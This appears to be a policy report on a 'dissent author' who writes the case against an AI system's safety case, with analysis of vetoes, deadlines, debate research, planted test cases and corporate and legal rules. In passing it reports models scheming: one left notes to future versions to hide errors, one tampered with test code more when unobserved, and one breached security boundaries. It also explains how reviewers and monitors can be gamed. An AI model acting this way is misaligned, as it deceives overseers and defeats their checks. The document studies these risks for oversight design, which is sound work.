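Critics also get evidence from employees, who can lose their jobs for sharing it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The central issue was what staff may share with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

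OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. After they published their open letter, it added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports. The company didn't describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

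The researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and did not say what he had done or when. He believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

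Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. Financial Express reports her saying that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once. The three also denied leaking details to The Information about new designs that make models harder to monitor. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to their letter, they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

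Both sides could be partly telling the truth. An employee might break a written rule that most of his colleagues also break, and the company might enforce it only against him because he is a nuisance. Or the researchers might have committed a serious breach unrelated to their warnings. To know which happened, an outsider would need to see the investigation and know how OpenAI treated people who shared similar information without criticising the company. The public has neither, so the dispute can't show whether OpenAI punishes critics.

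The researchers also say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. If so, many employees were willing to disagree openly, at least as part of a large group, but an employee who hands evidence to an outsider is more isolated.

The dispute shows how a company can discourage critics without intending to. Other employees saw three colleagues lose their jobs without learning exactly where the limit was, so a cautious person would now share less with METR even if every dismissal was justified. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't pull back completely, since it signed a new agreement with METR the next month, but the agreement was narrower in scope than METR wanted.

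The company should settle in advance what the dissent author can share and name someone to answer his questions about unclear cases within a day. If it wants to discipline him within, say, two years of an objection, it should give the board its reasons in writing. An investigator who reports to the board should then check whether the alleged breach happened and whether others who did the same received the same treatment. She can publish both findings without revealing the confidential information.

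### A timetable that makes delay costly

The proposer can give the dissent author everything he asks for and still leave him too little time to read it. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it still prioritised safety and pointed to its automated tools and its testing of nearly final models. Automation can save time, but a person still needs time to notice what the automated tests left out.

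The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

A proposer can also increase the losses from a delay. He might promise customers a date, reserve computing power that will stand idle, or switch off the older model that the researchers rely on. If this triples the loss from a wrongful block, from d to 3d, while the loss from a wrongful approval stays at 49d, the threshold rises from 2% to 3/52, or 5.8%. A model with a 4% risk now passes, although it is no safer than before.

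The executive can refuse to count any losses from delay that the proposer created after learning that a case against the proposal would be required. This will sometimes make a decision worse, because the losses are real even if the proposer caused them, but it removes the proposer's reason to create them next time.

The secretary can spot this tactic by comparing the date of each promise with the date of the case against. Customer contracts should make delivery conditional on approval, and the older model should stay in service until the decision. The company could also set the dissent author's time in proportion to the time the proposer's team spent on the safety case. At one working day for every five, a safety case that took 100 working days would give the dissent author 20.

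### When AI writes the arguments

An AI system can now draft the safety case, the case against and the executive's rebuttal in an afternoon. This helps whichever side has fewer people, usually the dissent author's.

When drafts take little effort to produce, a proposer can search for the argument that works best on the reader. Suppose an AI reviewer checks safety cases, and any one draft of a misleading argument has a 5% chance of getting past it. If the proposer can try 20 drafts and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The executive sees only the successful draft and learns that the reviewer approved it. The proposer should therefore not have access to the reviewing model before he submits, and the company should keep a record of every draft he tests on any model.

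Several AI reviewers may give less protection than expected if they share a weakness. If three reviewers each miss a flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses instead come from a weakness they all share, all three miss it about 10% of the time, more than twelve times as often.

Elliot Kim and colleagues found a good deal of such overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. It still makes sense for the dissent author to use another company's model, but he shouldn't count its agreement as a fully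 independent opinion.

Related models might also cooperate. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An AI reviewer from the same family could find a similar note in the logs it reads. It might not follow the instructions, but a person should search the logs for such notes before the reviewer starts.

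Even an AI assistant with no such motive can mislead the dissent author. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the output of their analysis agents was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If an agent finds nothing important in 10,000 pages of logs, the dissent author should read a random sample of the pages himself.

### Debate and persuasion

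An executive who reads a safety case and a case against the system, both written by AI, has to judge between writers who may know more than she does. Experiments on debate suggest she will judge better with both documents than with the safety case alone.

Julian Michael and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), asked judges to answer questions about long stories they hadn't read. In one version, one human expert who had read the story argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In the other, two such experts argued for opposite answers. The judges chose correctly 74% of the time with one expert and 84% with two.

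Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters for a similar task in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Making both debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, perhaps because it is easier to argue well for a true answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues got more mixed results in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which used AI judges weaker than the debaters. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

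These results support the case against, because a dissent author with good access to the logs knows things the executive doesn't. But they depend on conditions that a company may fail to provide. Each question in the experiments had a right answer, and somebody always argued for it. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software also checked the debaters' quotations against the story. If the proposer's AI system and the dissent author's both miss the real flaw, nobody will argue for the right answer. If the model under review has altered the logs, an accurate quotation from them proves very little.

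A writer can persuade readers much more easily when nobody argues the other side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

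People who are skilled at arguing don't keep an advantage over AI either. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* that AI systems had out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating money is different from judging a safety test, so we can't infer from this figure how often an executive would approve an unsafe model. The result is still a good reason not to pit a safety case polished by AI against a dissent author who has to write alone.

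Both sides should have the same AI tools and computing budget. Each factual claim should link to a log entry or test result, and someone who works for neither side should check a sample of the links. The executive should also discuss her rebuttal with the dissent author in person, without the text in front of her. If she can't explain why she rejected his main objection, an AI system probably made that decision for her.

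### Why a binding verdict attracts more pressure

A proposer gains little by silencing a critic whom the executive can ignore. The table uses the earlier figures to show what the proposer gains under each rule. The written-answer row assumes that having to write an answer makes the executive more careful. The third column averages over the 230 models that receive a "do not proceed", most of which are safe. The last column shows what the company loses if the dissent author catches 70% of unsafe models instead of 80%.

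| Rule | Rise in an unsafe model's chance of approval if nobody objects | Average rise for all models that draw objections | Extra loss to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 10 points | 6 points | 25d |
| Written answer | 25 points | 17 points | 61d |
| Escalation | 35 points | 9 points | 86d |
| Veto | 39 points | 18 points | 95d |

A proposer who knows that his model is unsafe gains almost four times as much from silencing the dissent author under a veto as under an advisory rule. He therefore has more reason to influence the appointment, keep the decision off the list of covered decisions, split the project, withhold logs or threaten someone's career. Trigger avoidance, which the board's staff must watch for under escalation, also becomes more tempting.

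Most proposers believe their models are safe, and for them the third column is a better guide. Escalation looks better there than the written-answer rule or the veto, because the board eventually approves most of the safe models it reviews. An honest but impatient proposer therefore has less reason to interfere with the verdict, although he still wants to avoid the delay.

Shared blind spots don't depend on anyone's incentives, so a stronger rule doesn't make two related models more likely to overlook the same flaw. But it may make the executive less careful about models that draw no objection, if she assumes the dissent author would have stopped anything dangerous.

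In the example, the veto remains a better rule than advice until the dissent author's detection rate falls to 22%. But that rate could fall by much more than the ten points in the table if a company adopts the veto and leaves the proposer in charge of appointments, access and deadlines.

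## Writing the rule and testing it

The more a rule can block, the harder people will look for gaps in it. The company should therefore write the whole rule, starting with the decisions it covers, before anyone has a particular model to defend.

### Covered decisions and the default outcome

In the running example, the list might cover starting or continuing a reinforcement learning run, giving a model a new permission inside the company, releasing it to customers, letting it train its successor, and publishing its weights. Each request should name the version of the model, the people who will use it, the tools it can reach, and the date the approval ends.

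These details are easy to leave out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes six outside reviewers' examination of Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers hadn't intended. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the argument to decide anything or had published it only as research. The argument didn't define severe harm, and it covered "internal deployment", which might have meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A dissent author needs to know what the proposed use is before he can judge whether it is safe.

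By default, nothing new should start until every required step is complete. Permissions already in use should expire unless they are renewed, for example every six months, so that the proposer has to ask again. The rule should include a short list of exceptions, because switching a model off can also be dangerous. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A model with that job should keep running under closer supervision while the company decides.

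### Matching verdicts to rules

The dissent author needs verdicts that different people would apply in the same way. A fixed threshold, such as a 10% chance that the model is unsafe, would be too lax for publishing the weights. It would also be too strict for a closely checked trial, where the executive could accept a 20% risk. Defining each verdict by the risk limit the company has set for the proposed use is better. The table gives one such rule, which becomes stricter as the objection becomes more serious and the step harder to reverse.

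| Dissent verdict | If the company can reverse the step | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor reservations": the risk is within the limit | The executive reads the case against and decides | The same |
| "Changes needed": the risk is over the limit, but a change he names would bring it within | The executive must answer in writing | The executive must answer in writing, and any change she accepts must be in place first |
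| "Do not proceed": the risk is over the limit, and he knows of no change that would fix it | The executive must answer; if he still objects, four of the seven board members must approve | The executive must answer; if he still objects, five of the seven must vote to override him |

The verdict should cover the whole project, because several faults that are tolerable separately may not be tolerable together.

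A step should count as reversible only if the proposer can show how the company would notice any harm it caused and undo that harm. Training a successor and publishing weights should always count as irreversible. The board's secretary can settle most other cases from a written list. A step that isn't on the list should count as irreversible until two board members agree otherwise.

### Deadlines

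Barrett and the five other reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind case. Together, they put in roughly four months of one person's work. A dissent author who works alone for ten days has about an eighth of that time.

The reviewers used the extra time to question an assumption behind the tests. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less skilled. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Neither failure involved concealment. Only the CrowdStrike failure clearly meets the reviewers'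 definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses, but one good counterexample is enough to weaken the assumption.

Ten working days might be enough for a small new permission. For an irreversible step, the company could give three people six weeks, slightly more time than Barrett's team had. If the executive then takes her full ten working days to answer and the board its full fifteen, a severe objection takes 11 weeks to settle, longer than the roughly seven weeks between OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and its publication of the GPT-6.2 system card. At OpenAI's pace, the dissent author has to start while the model is still in training. He can draft most of his objections from early versions, then use the allotted time only to cover what changed.

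### Emergencies

In an emergency, people may have to stop a model within minutes, before a dissent author could write anything. OpenAI introduced a rule for this after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security, when OpenAI's monitors detect that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule applies to training and tests in which the company's more capable models use tools.

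The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. In June, the responders saw no need to stop the security evaluation. Under this rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done because it was real.

A short deadline can also lead the person on call to dismiss alerts without looking, especially if the monitors raise ten false ones a night. The company should check a sample of dismissed alerts, and the person who can dismiss an alert shouldn't work for the proposer. The company should also decide in advance whether failed attempts count as incidents. thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a model's attempt to do something forbidden should count even if a safeguard stops it. He is right that a blocked attempt is still evidence about the model, and it does much less harm than a successful one.

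After an emergency stop, the executive should have to explain in writing why it is safe to restart. If the dissent author responds with "do not proceed", the restart should go to the board like any other decision. If an emergency instead requires the company to deploy a model quickly, the narrow exemption described earlier for vetoes should apply.

### One objection at three stages

Suppose the dissent author's first objection is that the model tampers with test code in 3% of tasks when testers remove clues that it is being tested, and in 1% when they leave the clues in.

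At this point the company wants to continue training. The model can do little direct damage because it works in a sealed environment without live internet access, as OpenAI says its own frontier models now do during training. The danger is that training will reward the tampering. The dissent author's verdict is "changes needed". He asks the proposer to correct the automated graders that give tampered tests full marks, repeat the measurement every week and pause the run if the rate rises above 3%. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend similar steps, including limits on test recognition that block a run if exceeded. The executive accepts the changes in writing and the run continues.

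By the end of training the rates have fallen to 0.9% and 0.3%, and the company wants to use the model for alignment research. The proposer says the problem has shrunk by 70%. The dissent author points out that the model still tampers three times as often when it has fewer clues that it is being tested, and that it would now be editing code researchers rely on. He changes his verdict to "do not proceed". The executive bars the model from editing test code, but the dissent author maintains his objection because the model could still alter the scripts that calculate the results. The board votes four to three for a month's trial in which people check everything the model produces. Four votes are enough because the company can reverse the trial.

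A month later, the proposer asks to let the model help train its successor. The dissent author objects on the same grounds, and the board again splits four to three. This time the veto stands because the step is irreversible, so an override needs five votes.

The company also wants to sell access to the model. Customers may check its code less carefully than the company's researchers did, but the company can limit what the model does for them and withdraw access if something goes wrong. The dissent author asks for a warning to customers and a limit on how long the model can work unattended. His verdict is "changes needed", so the executive only has to answer in writing. If the company later proposed publishing the weights, he might well go back to "do not proceed", because customers who had the weights could remove those limits.

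The objection should keep the same number throughout, and its record should follow the model. Otherwise the proposer could tell the board that the executive had already dealt with the matter during training, when she had only judged it tolerable in a sealed environment. The company should also keep a list of everything the model has helped to make, because it will need that list to undo the damage if the dissent author turns out to be right after the trial. OpenAI's guidelines call for a way to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that staff can remove the model's influence (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*).

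### The case for a single rule

All this is a lot for a busy executive to remember, so a company could instead adopt one rule: any verdict of "do not proceed" stops the project unless five board members vote to go ahead.

The earlier figures suggest that it would lose little. Suppose 750 of 1,000 decisions concern closely checked trials, where a wrongful approval is four times as bad as a wrongful block. The other 250 concern steps that are hard to reverse, where a wrongful approval is 49 times as bad as a wrongful block. The dissent author, the executive and the board judge models as before, and 5% of the models are unsafe at each stage.

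| Votes needed after "do not proceed" | Loss from trials | Loss from steps that are hard to reverse | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always four | 58d | 87d | 145d |
| Always five | 69d | 73d | 142d |
| Four for trials, five for other steps | 58d | 73d | 131d |

The graduated rule, which varies the number of votes required, avoids 11d of harm per 1,000 decisions compared with always requiring five votes. For a company that makes 20 decisions a year, that is equivalent to avoiding one wrongful block every four or five years. If wrongly approving the steps that are hard to reverse were 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, always requiring four votes would do 73d worse than the graduated rule, while always requiring five would still do only 11d worse. So a company that wants a single threshold should always require five votes.

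A single rule is also harder to evade, because nobody gains by describing an irreversible step as a trial. It is easier to learn from too, since every board vote tests the same procedure. A company that receives only four or five severe objections a year and divides them among several procedures may wait a decade to find out whether any of the procedures works.

The graduated rule has an advantage that the table doesn't measure. A small trial is often the easiest way to find out whether an objection is right, and a company that blocks trials too readily will have less evidence when it makes the larger decision. I expect this to matter most in a company with many doubtful models and good monitoring. A company with no experience of such rules could reasonably start by requiring five votes for everything, then relax the requirement for trials once its records show that the board is blocking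 too many useful ones.

### What OpenAI's guidelines require before training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines come close to a graduated rule for one decision, whether to start or continue a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also assign someone to argue against going ahead, in a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately assesses the risk. The training team must respond to the report. The safety case then goes to the senior leaders who approve the run, and any one of them can veto it.

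OpenAI's guidelines combine what this report calls a duty to answer with several vetoes. But the dissent author holds none of the vetoes, and his risk assessment doesn't send the decision to anyone new. If he concludes that the run is too dangerous and all the senior leaders disagree, the run goes ahead. The proposer's team answers him, so the leaders needn't put their own reasons in writing. The research lead or vice president who holds one of the vetoes can also be the person responsible for the run, and so may have little wish to use it.

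OpenAI tries to change that person's incentives. Senior leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company counts this in their performance reviews. This could help the dissent author if reviewers assessed whether the leader had dealt honestly with the author's objections. If they assessed only whether an incident had occurred, a leader could ignore the objections and be rewarded for good luck.

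卜 does not make clear how independent the dissent author is, because the Chinese wording could mean a member of another team or another member of the same one. The difference matters because someone who helped design the run would be criticising his own work and his manager's.

The guidelines handle changes after approval well. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs at once. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them, so they describe plans the company has not shown it can carry out.

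To use these guidelines, the company in the running example would have to extend them from training to internal use and let "do not proceed" reach the board. It could keep the leaders' individual vetoes, since each leader with a veto is another person the dissent author can try to persuade.

### Who can change the rule

If four board members can amend the rule, the five-vote requirement is only as strong as a four-vote requirement. Four members who lack the fifth vote to override the dissent author can abolish his veto and approve the project at the same meeting.

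A company can readily change its own safety policy. Anthropic's log of amendments lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. Some changes were small and had sensible reasons. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. Testers may well have worked better with more time. But a company that doubles a deadline after missing it should expect outsiders to wonder whether it will also extend the next one it misses.

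The change in February 2026 was much larger. Under the previous version of the policy, once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised. On 24 February, a complete rewrite of the policy took effect, which dropped the earlier implied commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate.

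The timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape the threshold, since a rewrite on that scale probably took months. The company had substantive reasons, mainly the danger of pausing alone and the old policy's incentive to withhold bad news. Defenders add that the first attempt at a new kind of policy was always likely to need rebuilding. Critics reply that a company hasn't really committed to pausing under some condition if it can drop the condition when it is close to being met. Both points seem right to me, and they suggest that people should be able to amend a rule, but only slowly and only if the rule doesn't restrain them.

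In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers a pause appropriate. The clarification is useful, but it only permits a pause, so Anthropic can't violate it by choosing not to pause.

A better amendment procedure would require five votes to weaken the rule and four to strengthen it. Removing a covered decision, softening a verdict or lengthening the proposer's deadlines would count as weakening. No change would apply to a model already under review, and a weaker rule would take effect only after 90 days. The dissent author would write a case against the amendment, and the company would publish the old and new texts side by side. Anthropic provides marked-up comparisons for several smaller revisions but lists none for the February rewrite, where readers most needed help seeing what it had removed.

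A company can also change a rule without editing it. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, warn that if conduct that was normal one month can be grounds for dismissal the next, nobody will know where the limit is. Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals, but the warning applies to any company. A dissent author with a written right to see the logs may still stop asking for them if he sees a colleague punished for asking.

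### What governments require

A company can't amend a law, so a legal duty to produce a case against would be more durable. None of the main rules for frontier AI in Europe or the United States appears to create such a duty.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks but doesn't require anyone to write the opposing argument. It applies to risks such as an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models released to the public. It covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The alignment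 research in the running example might be covered, but the company would have some room to argue that it isn't.

State laws in the United States seem to concentrate on disclosure and outside checks. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. He says the bill would stop states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and would undo most of the leading AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A published safety plan could include a case against the system, but it doesn't have to.

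The draft bill would also make it hard for the federal government to stop a training run. The Commerce Secretary would have to prove to a court in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, explain how and when the harm could happen, and show that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Wiblin isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would be enough, because the risk has to be "present or impending". The White House could still use other powers, such as export controls. But under the bill itself, the government would have to prove the danger, much as Thiokol's engineers had to before the Challenger launch.

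The White House accord asks for more internal scrutiny but isn't legally binding. thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* lists its main elements as voluntary commitments, robust internal control, and layers of internal and external review. A company could meet the second and third with either a case against the system or an ordinary audit. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI relies partly on outside assessors and describes their work as complementing its safety cases. An assessor who checks whether a claim is true can find serious faults but doesn't have to make the best argument for stopping.

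For now, a company that wants a case against an AI system will have to impose that requirement on itself. It could make the requirement harder to drop by writing it into contracts with customers or investors, who could then object if the company stopped following it.

### Planted safety cases

The calculations so far assume that the dissent author catches 80% of unsafe models. The company can test this by giving him safety cases with known flaws. The secretary might take an old safety case, remove a failed test or alter a log, and submit it as new. Only she and one board member would know, and they would cancel the request before anyone acted on an approval.

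Suppose he reviews 20 flawed cases and catches every flaw. It would be wrong to conclude that he never misses one. If his true miss rate is m, the chance that he catches all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The company can therefore be 95% confident only that he misses no more than about 14% of such flaws. Someone who missed one in seven would still get a perfect score nearly 5% of the time. He would have to catch all the flaws in 59 cases to lower that 14% limit to 5%, and all the flaws in 299 cases to lower it to 1%. If he missed one of the 20, the limit would rise to about 22%.

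The same arithmetic applies to the model's own work. If reviewers check 200 of its code changes and find no sabotage, up to 1.5% of its changes could still be sabotaged, or about 150 in 10,000.

Twenty cases are still enough to answer some useful questions. In the earlier example, the veto remained better than advice until the dissent author's detection rate fell to 22%. Someone with a rate that low would catch nine or more of 20 flaws less than 2% of the time, so a score of nine would be good evidence that the veto is better than advice. But telling a rate of 80% from one of 74%, the point at which the veto lost its advantage over escalation, would take about 300 cases.

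The secretary should also plant sound safety cases, because a dissent author who objects to everything would pass a test that contained only flawed ones. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the author should object to about four of 20 sound cases. If he objects to 12, his objections will wrongly block training or deployment too often.

A full review takes weeks, so a company that makes 20 decisions a year can't also plant 20 complete cases. It could plant single sections that take a day or two each, and put one complete planted case a year in front of the executive and the board. The complete case would show whether a flaw the reviewer reports is included in the briefing and affects the vote.

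Like an AI model being tested, the dissent author may recognise a planted case and read it more carefully than usual. Somebody in the company also had to think of each planted flaw, whereas a model that manipulates evidence may produce a kind nobody has imagined. The 14% limit therefore applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and the rate for the most dangerous flaws could be far higher.

### Replaying past decisions

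The company can also test a draft rule by giving an old decision to people who weren't involved, with only the evidence available at the time. OpenAI could do this with the warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, from its models' first access to the open internet to the server crash in July. For each sign, the reviewers would ask who would have had to act under the proposed rule, what those people knew, and what would have happened if they had done nothing. A draft that depends on someone volunteering bad news would probably fail each of these tests.

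When the company tests the rule on past decisions, it should include decisions that turned out well. If it replays only disasters, a rule that blocks everything will look perfect. It should also be careful about using AI assistants in the test, because a model trained after a famous accident may have learned the outcome in training. Changing the names and dates helps a little, but using a model trained before the accident is safer.

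When nobody knows how many flaws a safety case has, two teams can review it separately to estimate the number. Suppose one finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. The two teams together found 14, so about six remain. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the teams search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low.

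The review by Barrett and his colleagues could serve as a model for such a team. They listed ways the system could cause harm before judging the safety case, looked for doubts about each step, and then developed the three most promising arguments against the conclusion. They also gave Google DeepMind a chance to comment on a draft. A replay should give the original decision-makers the same chance, because one of them may know why an obvious objection was wrong.

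### What to log

For each decision, the log should hold the first verdict and any later one, the risk estimate, the executive's answers, the votes, and the conditions of approval. OpenAI recommends storing records of its agents' actions so that nobody can alter them, and the company should store its own officials' verdicts the same way.

Annual totals will not be very informative, because chance could easily explain a change from one overridden veto this year to three next year. Patterns within the cases are more informative. If the limit is 2% and the dissent author's estimates are often 1.8% or 1.9% but hardly ever 2.1%, someone is probably persuading him to stay below the limit, or he is persuading himself to. If most of his verdicts soften after he meets the proposer, the secretary should check whether the projects changed as much as the verdicts did.

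The company should decide in advance which findings will lead it to review the rule. One might be that the board has overridden five vetoes in a row, which could mean that the dissent author objects too readily or that its members have stopped listening. Another might be that a single safeguard the executive promised in her answer wasn't working on the day the model started. An auditor can check that in an afternoon, without statistics.
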